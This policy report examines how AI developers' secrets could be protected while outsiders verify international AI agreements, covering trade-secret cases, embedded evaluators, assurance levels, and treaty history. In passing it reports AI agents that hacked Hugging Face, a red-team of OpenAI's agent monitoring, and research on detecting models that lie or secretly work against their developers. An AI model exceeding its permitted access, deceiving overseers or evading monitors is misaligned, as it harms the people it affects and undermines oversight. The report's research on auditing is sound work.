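The best-documented theft of AI know-how was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), and a later indictment put the number above 1,000. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China that planned to train large models.

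In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The ruling described the thefts as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months in prison. Ding is appealing, and in October the United States imposed sanctions on five connected Chinese entities (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Ding still removed a thousand files from one of the world's best-defended companies, so a professional thief could presumably do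 better.

AI companies have also sued each other over trade secrets. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of hiring xAI engineers and encouraging them to bring secrets, including source code. A federal judge dismissed the case for the second time in June 2026. In July, Apple sued OpenAI and two former employees, alleging that one had kept a company laptop and exploited a login flaw to download dozens of files about hardware, according to The Irish Times' *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft* (2026). Apple later said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. Apple's claims are a competitor's allegations, and they concern hardware, not methods of training models.

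Outsiders can also reach developers' secrets through suppliers. In spring 2026, hackers broke into Mercor, a contractor that provides training data to several leading developers. The attack may have exposed some of the developers' training methods, and Meta suspended its work with Mercor, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

None of these cases involved an inspector. Ding and the people in the company lawsuits were employees, Mercor was a supplier, and Anthropic published its own code by mistake. This is only slightly reassuring, because no treaty inspector has yet had the chance to steal from an AI company. Court cases also give a skewed picture of what leaks, because prosecutors can find a record of an engineer downloading files but not of one remembering how a rival trains its models.

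### When inspectors change jobs

AI companies would like to hire any inspector skilled enough to understand a training log. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. They also advise an AI inspectorate to learn from the chemical weapons agency, which loses talent because it makes its staff leave after seven years. A similar rule for AI would regularly force inspectors who had seen several developers' secrets to find new jobs.

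The law might do little to stop a former inspector's new employer from benefiting from what the inspector learned. In the xAI case, the judge held that asking new recruits about their past work does not amount to encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026). A confidentiality agreement would still bind the inspector, but enforcing it would require proof that a particular idea came from an inspection.

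*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people moving between AI companies and their auditors, in both directions. If capabilities really change every 6 to 24 months, settings and forecasts would lose much of their commercial value during a wait of a year or two. The wait would give less protection to site layouts or lasting techniques. The inspectorate would probably have to pay people while they waited, which could be expensive at AI salaries. A cooling-off period also wouldn't help with inspectors on loan from a rival government, because they go straight back to the employer the Prover fears most.

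### Are some figures safe to share?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argues in a 2026 report that AI companies could publish far more than they do. It says the leading American and Chinese companies probably already understand most industry-level technical measurements, such as how performance improves with computation, so publishing them would hardly change who is ahead. IFP notes that publication used to be normal. OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in 2020, and Google published detailed findings on the effects of computation, data and architecture in 2022. IFP makes an exception for new breakthroughs, particularly those that foreign companies lack.

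This is persuasive for the total in the running example. A competitor can already estimate the total for a large run fairly well from the size of the site and its power supply, and the Prover could round the figure to reveal even less.

The argument is weaker for the finer details. IFP offers no direct evidence of what Chinese companies know, and the same report says that outsiders have a poor understanding of how progress depends on the scale of one kind of reinforcement learning. Every leading company may have worked this out, but if their answers differ, publication would help whichever company had the worst one. The share of training devoted to reinforcement learning is also something Shavit suggests an agreement might regulate.

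An inspection also produces figures about one company, whereas IFP's claim about what rivals already know concerns the industry as a whole. Averaging figures across companies gives limited protection because there are so few leading developers. If three companies contributed to an average, any two of them could pool their figures and calculate the third's. IFP does want individual companies to publish how they divide their computers between tasks and what data they train on, but its main argument is that the public interest outweighs commercial secrecy. A government might accept that argument for its own companies and still refuse to give the same figures to a rival state.

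## Observed practice: how much access AI companies have given outsiders

A government would find it easier to accept foreign inspectors if its AI companies already gave outsiders access, and several American companies started doing so during 2026. Most of these outsiders are evaluators, organisations that test whether a model is dangerous and whether the developer's safeguards work. The developer invites them, and they study how models behave, not how much computation went into training. The terms of their access still show which secrets a developer will reveal to people it trusts, and how much of that information it will let them publish.

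### From questions and answers to a desk in the office

In the most limited form of access, evaluators send a model questions and read its answers, as a customer would, but before release. OpenAI gave outside testers, including the American and British governments' AI safety institutes, early versions of o3, a 2025 model, as well as the final candidate, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Even this much access can leak secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that people have used questions and answers alone to work out features of a model, extract training data and train imitations.

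It is hard to tell how deep government tests go. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Officials had renegotiated them from agreements made under President Biden (The Star, *US to assess new AI models before their release*, 2026). Under a later voluntary framework, developers can give the government up to 30 days with a model before trusted commercial partners receive it (Enterprise DNA, 2026). But the White House has refused to publish its framework for evaluating models, as Nolan (2026) reported in August, so outsiders can't check what its testers may ask for or keep.

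A developer reveals more when it gives outsiders access to unreleased models and their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, this access between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it notes, no company removed anything important to the report's conclusions.

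OpenAI set tighter limits that summer, after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice. Goyal and colleagues note that the investigators had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public.

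A deeper level of access includes code, internal documents and staff interviews. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), the researchers had access to the internal codebase, the monitor's instructions and settings, and internal documentation, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff, and the public account appeared ten weeks after the visit ended.

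Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people from Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, would work inside OpenAI for four months. That is more than fifteen times the working time of the three-week review. OpenAI promised them selected unreleased models, versions saved during training, relevant training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers. Apollo still considers the access too narrow. Its head of research complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

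The broadest access on offer is "employee-like" access, which leading developers promised in September 2026. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has begun giving this access to a METR team. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge, but Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI's current arrangements fall well short of it.

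Some evaluators also study the model's internal workings. Goodfire, a company that does this kind of research, is analysing OpenAI's models on these terms, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In all these embedded arrangements, the evaluators apparently use the models on the developer's systems and do not take a copy of the weights.

### What evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators can see far more than they can publish. METR spent part of its time at Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended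 on that material. It also published a table describing important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

METR wanted to measure the pace of research, and Anthropic judged that much of the best evidence would help a competitor. This is direct evidence that a useful inspection can expose know-how. Anthropic also says it can't publicly share information about computation and training. The declarations in the running example would require that kind of information, but only as a single total.

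OpenAI's terms are stricter in some ways. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December 2026 to review OpenAI's tests of how its models behave. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its team can examine at least one model used only inside the company but can't publish any results about it. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions, but its foundation's safety committee receives the full version. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

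These rules keep secrets from readers of the report, but not from the evaluators, whom the developer trusts to keep them confidential. In an inspection by a rival state, the Prover would most fear disclosure to the inspector, who would already have seen the secrets before the report was redacted.

### Keeping auditors inside the developer's security

Working on site protects material too large to memorise. If auditors use the developer's machines behind the developer's own security, the developer doesn't have to send them model weights or training data, or secure a second site. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive information on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues also propose having AI summarise or analyse material too secret to show the auditors at all.

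The arrangement limits Transluce's independence. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, supplies their devices and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce has tried to preserve some independence by refusing payment and promising to report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. It can also take disputes to the safety committee. These safeguards are probably enough to expose an uncooperative developer, but they would be much less useful against a dishonest one, which could show the auditors a doctored system on machines it controls.

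Commercial ties are another problem. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. Goyal and colleagues describe a broader choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many independent auditors who see less. A developer can embed only so many people, so relying on embedded evaluators also leaves fewer outsiders to check one another's work.

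### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose ranking audits by how much confidence they justify, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- **AAL-1** matches the best practice of January 2026. The company opens enough for auditors to examine a particular system, but they depend heavily on what it tells them.
- **AAL-2** requires the company to open more non-public information, and to let auditors examine risks across the whole organisation and rely less on its statements.
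- **AAL-3** extends to the full range of relevant systems and internal processes, and auditors take still less for granted.
- **AAL-4** requires enough access for auditors to rule out any deception that would change their conclusions.

Auditors could get access to the model's internals, the training process, the division of computers between projects, records of management decisions, and staff interviews. How much access a company has to give to each depends on the scope of the audit and the assurance level (AAL). Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all advanced developers and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 currently impossible for technical and organisational reasons.

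A Verifier facing a rival state would want something close to AAL-4 because it can't assume that the Prover is honest. The agreement might cover much less than a full safety audit, such as one number for each training run, which should make the task easier. But the voluntary audits of 2026 were not designed to work against a Prover determined to deceive, so they would need much more development before they could serve as treaty inspections.

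### Can more questions replace deeper access?

Developers could keep more secrets if auditors could make up for shallow access by asking more questions or using more computing power. Goyal and colleagues tested this possibility with simulated audits. For each task, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied the probe's level of access to the model, the number of queries it could make, and its size. Access ranged from the model's final answer, to the numerical scores behind that answer, to the hidden layers, which hold the intermediate results of the model's calculation.

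For a fairness audit, asking more questions was a good substitute for deeper access. The probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, using 1,650 small models. Asking more questions reduced its error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 for deeper access. This makes sense because an auditor can measure the gap by collecting enough of the model's answers.

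In the second task, a dishonest developer reported the model's answer to a different question from the one the auditor had asked. If the auditor saw only yes-or-no answers, the probe did no better than guessing, however many questions the auditor asked and however large the probe was. The probe improved with access to the scores and the hidden layers, and the layer closest to the input helped as well as the one closest to the output.

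In the third task, the probe had to detect whether a large language model was lying. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Lie-detection probes did slightly worse with thirty times as much data and no access to hidden layers than with a small sample and access to one hidden layer. Deeper access beyond that first layer helped very little, and making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035. A developer might therefore satisfy this kind of audit by giving auditors access to one hidden layer and keeping the rest closed. However, the probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. Even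 with the most data and access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on those lies, and in some cases more data or access lowered the score.

The second task is the closest to arms control, where the main worry is that the Prover will substitute something false. Its result suggests that the Verifier can't always make up for limited access with more data when it most needs to. But the models in that task were tiny, with five inputs each, and "compute" meant the size of the auditor's probe, not the ability to rerun part of a training run. Goyal and colleagues also say that better methods might do more with the same resources. These figures therefore shouldn't be used to estimate how much data or compute could replace access in treaty inspections.

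### What companies have promised, and what governments can compel

Six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Its commitments are voluntary, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The companies committed to bring in outside auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that they have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. President Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

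A deadline for hiring an auditor does not determine what the auditor may see, so a company could probably meet it while giving quite shallow access. OpenAI has presented its embedded assessments as fulfilling the Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, even though the assessments fall short of Altman's pledge.

US authorities can also compel disclosure, usually after something has gone wrong. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). California requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents",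 but Goyal and colleagues note that its definition is too narrow to cover the Hugging Face hack.

The European Union has the broadest legal power to demand access. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model through an interface or other technical means and request source code. The Commission may appoint independent experts to help. Officials must protect trade secrets. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026.

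Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so the EU AI Office's power is the closest thing yet to a foreign inspector's right of access. That power depends on companies wanting to sell in the EU, and a company that finds the demands intolerable can stop selling there. The AI Act also exempts models that a government builds solely for its armed forces.

### From invited auditors to foreign inspectors

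The audits of 2026 show that developers can let outsiders read code, question staff and work with unreleased models while continuing to do business. This makes the objection that such access is unworkable much weaker than it was before 2026, when a company could plausibly have raised it. Treaty drafters could also reuse tested wording from these arrangements, such as the provision that lets an evaluator say publicly that a refusal or redaction affected its conclusions.

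The access AI companies have given outside evaluators is poor evidence of how much access a company would give a rival. A developer can refuse an evaluator it distrusts, sue one that leaks, and decline to invite it again. METR and Apollo need developers' trust to keep working, whereas an intelligence service might think one good secret worth losing all future access. Even if none of these evaluators ever leaks anything, that would be little evidence that inspectors would keep secrets their own government wants.

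The evaluators also examine only what the developer chooses to show them. Nobody has asked them to search for undeclared training runs, which a Verifier would have to do at companies and military laboratories that had not volunteered for inspection.

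## Expert assessments: AI verification measures ranked by what they expose

Most checks on an AI agreement would need less access than OpenAI gives an evaluator working in its office. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have surveyed the options, from photographing data centres to reading code, and have judged how well each would work and what it might reveal. They relied on judgement because hardly anyone has tried the measures on an AI company, let alone on a rival state, and there are no figures for how much information they would reveal.

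### How the surveys sort the measures

The simplest option is self-reporting by the Prover, which exposes only what it chooses to disclose. Rules and initiatives in the European Union, the United States and China already include some self-reporting by AI developers. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the organisation's scientific advisers, warns that self-reporting can't replace checks by outsiders.

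*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods of outside checking by whose permission the Verifier needs. The Verifier can use satellites, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial records without the suspected state's permission, but needs it to send inspectors into data centres, chip factories or AI developers' offices. The other two methods, chips that report their location and chips that report forbidden uses, depend on rules for chip makers. Whether a method needs permission is a poor guide to how much it exposes, because a whistleblower acting without the government's permission can reveal far more than an inspector who counts chips.

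*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates each measure's feasibility and estimates how long it would take to develop, assuming that a state might spend billions of dollars on cheating. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone and hopes for an international agreement to prevent it. MIRI's *Summary*, published in March 2026, restates their findings for a wider audience.

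The newest survey, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), has both Chinese and Western authors. The Safe AI Forum published it on 24 November. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Audits and interviews presumably belong to the first, cryptographic proofs to the second, and chip and data-centre monitoring to the third. Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing, and contact with officials and companies.

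### From least to most revealing

The table ranks nine measures by the worst leak that seems plausible. The ranking gives more weight to secrets that a measure reveals by design than to secrets that somebody would have to break in to get.

| Measure | What the Verifier sees | Worst plausible leak | What it can confirm | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling plant, power lines | Little that a rival couldn't already get | That a large site exists, and its rough size | In use |
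| Power and supply-chain data | A site's electricity supply; shipments of chips and equipment | Stocks, suppliers, and purchases that broke export controls | Rough computing capacity | Customs checks in use; power estimates unproven |
| Chip counts on site | The number and type of chips, and the layout of the halls | A plan useful for an attack | A ceiling on the site's computation | Under a year |
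| Power sensors | The chips' power draw from moment to moment | The site's efficiency and the timing of experiments | Whether declared jobs account for the site's work | Under two years at best |
| Fingerprints from network taps | Hashes of the data passing between chips | A short secret, such as a model's settings, if someone has rigged the tap | That data shown later is the data the chips used | Disputed: months to years |
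| Staff interviews and whistleblowers | What employees say | Everything a defector knows | Undeclared runs and sites, if a witness talks | Ready, but reliability disputed |
| Re-running samples of work | A yes or no from a neutral data centre | Code, training data and saved weights, if the centre's security fails | That a declared run happened as described | One to five years |
| Code review | The programs | Training methods, which a reader can remember | What kind of job the chips are doing | Ready |
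| Direct access to weights | The model | The model | The model's size and behaviour | Ready, if the Prover allowed it |

Most of the times in the last column are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024. By their most optimistic estimate, re-running could have been ready in late 2025, but MIRI's summary still lists trusted computing infrastructure as a research target.

The surveys support the broad order. Wasil and colleagues describe satellite imagery as less intrusive than other intelligence work, and warn that inspecting AI developers may pose a disproportionate risk to proprietary algorithms. In the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues consider it "exceedingly unlikely" that an inspector using only human senses would learn anything highly sensitive in a data centre. Scher and Thiergart would prefer to rely on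 power and network readings because code is so sensitive. They say that if governments need international verification, code and weights may be among their most sensitive secrets, comparable to the location of nuclear weapons. Several people worked on more than one of these surveys (Aaron Scher and Miles Brundage each co-wrote two), so the agreement among them is weaker evidence than it might seem.

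The finer distinctions in this ranking are inferences. Power sensors come after chip counts because they track computing activity as well as equipment. Taps come next because they sit on the cables that carry the model. Access to weights comes last, although a company might fear code review more because it exposes training methods, which can stay useful for longer than weights.

Wasil and colleagues seem to contradict the Oxford report when they call data-centre inspections invasive, because they mean a broader kind of inspection. Harack and colleagues mean inspectors walking past the racks, whereas Wasil and colleagues also include checks of the chips' activity logs and the records of training runs.

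Interviews are the hardest to place, and Harack and colleagues would probably put them lower in the table, among the most revealing measures. They call interviews a blunt instrument and think no state would accept thorough ones where its security was at stake. A whistleblower who defected could reveal every important secret they knew. The table ranks interviews as less revealing than re-running and code review because one employee knows only part of a project and can't memorise a model.

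The surveys also disagree about whether talking to staff would work. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Harack and colleagues think whistleblowing could work in academic research in open societies but not in armed forces or secret government projects, where the Prover can choose loyal people and keep everyone else away. Harack and colleagues have the stronger argument for a small secret project, but a run that needed 29,000 chips would involve many more people, including builders and electricians, and one of them might talk.

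If every safeguard worked perfectly, re-running and taps would both move up beside satellite images, because re-running would reveal only a yes or no and taps would reveal little beyond the volume and timing of traffic. Interviews would stay roughly where they are, because no equipment can filter what a person says.

### Why the order changes with the rule

Suppose an agreement lets a site serve customers but not train large models. Thousands of chips training one model must keep exchanging corrections to its weights, while a group of a hundred or so can answer customers by itself, with only text going in and out. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the site into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and a slow one to the outside. Inspectors and cameras would check the cabling without anyone needing to read code.

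A hypothetical limit of one gigabit a second shows how strong this could be. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one full exchange of corrections would be 2 trillion bytes and take about four and a half hours. At one exchange per step, a run of a million steps would take about 500 years. The same link could carry about 20 million words of text a second, far more than a pod is likely to need to serve its customers.

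How well the limit works depends on how developers train their models. A method that exchanged corrections only once every 500 steps would cut the 500 years to one, and compressing the corrections would cut it further. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that advances in training across distant sites might defeat the scheme. A strict limit could also prevent a pod from serving images or video. But as long as the limit works, it lets the Verifier check a rule about training while exposing little more than a chip count would.

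A ban on certain training data would be much harder to check discreetly. Chip counts and power readings don't show what data a model was trained on, so the Verifier would need to re-run samples of the training or read the code and data.

If the rule covers military computers, the location of the chips may itself be secret. An enemy could then use a chip count that would be harmless at a commercial site as a list of targets. Harack and colleagues propose research on data centres built into containers, which inspectors could examine before the owner moved them somewhere undisclosed. Monitoring equipment would continue to report on the work without revealing the new location. Chips that estimate their position from how long a signal takes to reach distant servers would be a compromise, since they might reveal only the general area.

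### Why it also changes with the design

A network tap that copies traffic would give the Verifier the weights, data and code that cross the cable, so it would belong at the bottom of the table. If the tap sends only fingerprints of that traffic, it reveals almost nothing, but fingerprints alone can't show that a training run obeyed the rules. To show that, the Prover has to produce some of the original data later, inside a neutral data centre, where a program checks it against the fingerprints. This moves part of the exposure from the cable to the data centre. The Verifier can choose a small random sample after the fingerprints are fixed, so the Prover can't prepare only the compliant parts.

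Whistleblowing can also be designed to reveal much less. Harack and colleagues describe an ideal version in which selected employees regularly visit a secure neutral place, where each can send a single bit indicating whether something is wrong. A computer combines many answers before either government sees the result. Employees don't have to defect or describe any technology. The Prover could still hide the forbidden project from those employees or threaten their families.

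Delaying disclosure also reduces exposure. The Prover can commit to a fact today and reveal it after an agreed time, which the two sides could shorten as they gain confidence. A year-old record of where chips were, or how much a laboratory was training, is less useful to a rival. But a false declaration might also go unnoticed for a year, which is a long time given how fast AI advances.

### Six layers of verification

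Since every measure has gaps, most of the surveys recommend using several. Baker and colleagues drew on the existing literature and 18 interviews with experts to propose six layers, each of which they think could verify compliance by itself if states built it fully:

1. **Security features in AI chips** could record what each chip does. They offer the clearest view of the work, but a state may not trust the chips' supplier, and owners may have to replace insecure chips.
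2. **Network taps** would compare the traffic between chips with the declared work. Engineers could fit them to existing chips, although the strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip.
3. **Analogue sensors**, such as power meters, would show whether the declared jobs, checked by re-running samples, account for all of a site's work.
4. **Whistleblower programmes** would let staff report violations confidentially and within a narrow scope.
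5. **Interviews** might expose inconsistencies between employees' accounts. Better lie detectors could help, but governments could abuse them.
6. **National intelligence** would use spies, hacking and intercepted communications. A state can do this alone, but it is adversarial and others can't easily check what it finds.

The last three are the closest to ready because they need no new equipment. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement rather than a layer. Amodo gives taps and power monitors a smaller role, as supporting tools that some verification schemes need.

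Harack and colleagues illustrate the value of combining independent checks. If a cheat has a 20 per cent chance of getting past one and a 5 per cent chance of getting past another, the chance of beating both is

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1 per cent

The calculation works only if the two measures can't fail for the same reason. Whistleblower programmes and interviews may well fail together, because a government can defeat both by frightening its engineers into silence. An interview and a network tap make a better pair, because the tap doesn't depend on engineers being willing to talk.

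Each added measure also exposes more information, and Harack and colleagues accept that a combination might threaten a state's security more than any single measure. Two moderately reliable measures that reveal almost nothing could therefore be preferable to one highly reliable measure that reveals a lot.

Forecasts for taps differ widely. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install monitoring equipment outside the chips after as little as several months of focused work, though they admit that the cost and difficulty at scale are unclear. Scher and Thiergart allow two to five years for a related family of devices that monitor or restrict chips. Baker and colleagues consider even proving from the traffic that a group of chips ran only the declared job an open research problem. The longer estimates seem safer because, even after a device works in a laboratory, two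 hostile governments must each be satisfied that the other hasn't rigged it.

### Inspectors in place of unfinished technology

Scher and Thiergart's most useful finding is that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. In 2024 they thought chips that could securely report their own location were at least two years away, whereas inspectors could visit, count the chips and install cameras almost immediately, a point MIRI repeated in 2026. Inspectors could also read the code running on a site's chips today, without waiting for secure monitoring devices.

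The Prover gives up much more in the second case, because only that one reveals its training methods. Two governments that reached an agreement in a hurry could therefore learn fairly safely how many chips each had at declared sites, but they would have more trouble learning what the chips were doing.

Temporary access may be a reasonable compromise. An inspector would read the code for the site's usual approved work while instruments recorded the chips' power use and network activity. Afterwards the Verifier would watch only the instruments and return if the pattern changed. This should be harder to fool than instruments alone, which a state could deceive by running training, say, 20 per cent more slowly so that it looked like serving customers, a delay the state could easily tolerate.

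The compromise has weaknesses too. The inspector would have to return after every major software change, and might struggle to tell whether the code they were shown was the code running on the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest using neutral inspectors, or inspectors who live at the site and have limited contact with their home country, but this would slow a leak rather than prevent it.

Human inspectors are also slow. Nvidia shipped about 3.76 million data-centre chips in 2023, according to a study that Harack and colleagues cite. If checking one chip took a minute, 100 inspectors working eight hours a day would need 78 working days to check them all. Inspectors could carry out a one-off census but not a monthly one, so Harack and colleagues would use them for an initial check, random samples, and visits after maintenance or a specific suspicion.

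Dong is more confident about the technology. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong says modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. That is true of some narrow facts, but zero-knowledge proofs are still too slow for a whole large training run.

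### Building AI data centres away from military sites

Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres on military bases or beside other sensitive equipment, as does the Oxford report. A glance at a new weapon or an advanced production line may reveal a good deal, unlike a glance at a rack of AI chips. If a data centre shares a site with such equipment, the government has a legitimate reason to refuse even a chip count.

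Scher and Thiergart would also separate AI chips from ordinary computers. A power meter on the whole building is of little use if other work inside also draws a lot of power, and shutting the building down in an emergency could cut off services unrelated to AI. They rate both kinds of separation as highly feasible within one or two years.

This advice is unusually practical because a government can follow it without a treaty or new technology, though doing so costs much less before construction than after. It is harder to apply to armed forces that rent computers from commercial cloud companies. Moving their work to separate buildings would make the commercial sites easier to inspect, but would also create sites closed to inspectors, where a government could hide a forbidden training run.

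Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement could begin by exempting a limited number of sites or jobs from some checks, and lower the limit over time. The Verifier would then know roughly how much computing those checks did not cover. But the number and size of the exemptions might also show how much of its computing the Prover devotes to military AI, which the separate buildings were supposed to hide.

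## The treaty record: how inspections grew more intrusive and then receded

Nuclear rivals have bargained over access for more than sixty years, and their treaties show how much inspection each would tolerate. In 1963 the Soviet Union refused to admit even a handful of inspectors a year, but by 1988 it was letting American inspectors live outside one of its missile factories. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material doesn't go into weapons, adopted rules that let it ask to visit almost any place in a country at a day's notice. Inspections between the United States and Russia have since stopped.

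### Three inspections or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. Explosions in the air were easy to detect from abroad, but seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Western governments wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. The United States at first insisted on twelve to twenty visits a year, then lowered its demand to between eight and ten, as Kennedy (1963) explained in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*. By April 1963 the West was asking for seven, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that he considered anything above three tantamount to spying.

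The gap could have mattered a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seismographs left 50 unexplained tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and that inspectors picked tremors at random and always recognised a test site. Three visits would give a 28 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and seven would give 55 per cent. In the earlier worked example, cheating stopped being worthwhile at a detection chance of 38 per cent, so seven visits would be enough to deter it but three would not.

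Both sides looked for ways to limit what inspections could expose. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying while inspectors travelled to a site, as long as they could confirm they had reached the right place. Khrushchev suggested automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", at three places in the Soviet Union. Kennedy replied that these places were outside the most active earthquake zones, so the stations would help detect tremors but do little to identify their cause. In April the Western ambassadors reportedly proposed pooling the visits into a total of about 30 over seven years, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

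Another obstacle was that the West wanted to settle how inspectors would work before fixing a quota, while the Soviet Union wanted to fix the quota first. An American negotiator had also discussed quotas with a Soviet minister without an interpreter, and the Soviet side believed afterward that Washington would accept two to four inspections. Daley calls both sides' figures political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, which seems right, since neither government derived its number from seismology.

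The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 persuaded Kennedy and Khrushchev to try again for a test ban, but in July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three on-site inspections a year. Ten days later, the negotiators initialled a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, all of which the parties could monitor without entering each other's territory. The treaty did not cover underground tests, which continued.

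### SALT I: limits that a satellite could count

The next agreements avoided the problem by admitting no inspectors. SALT I, the pair of US-Soviet agreements signed in 1972, limited missile defences and froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each side monitored the other by its own national technical means, mainly satellite photographs, which had improved greatly since the first successful American ones in 1960.

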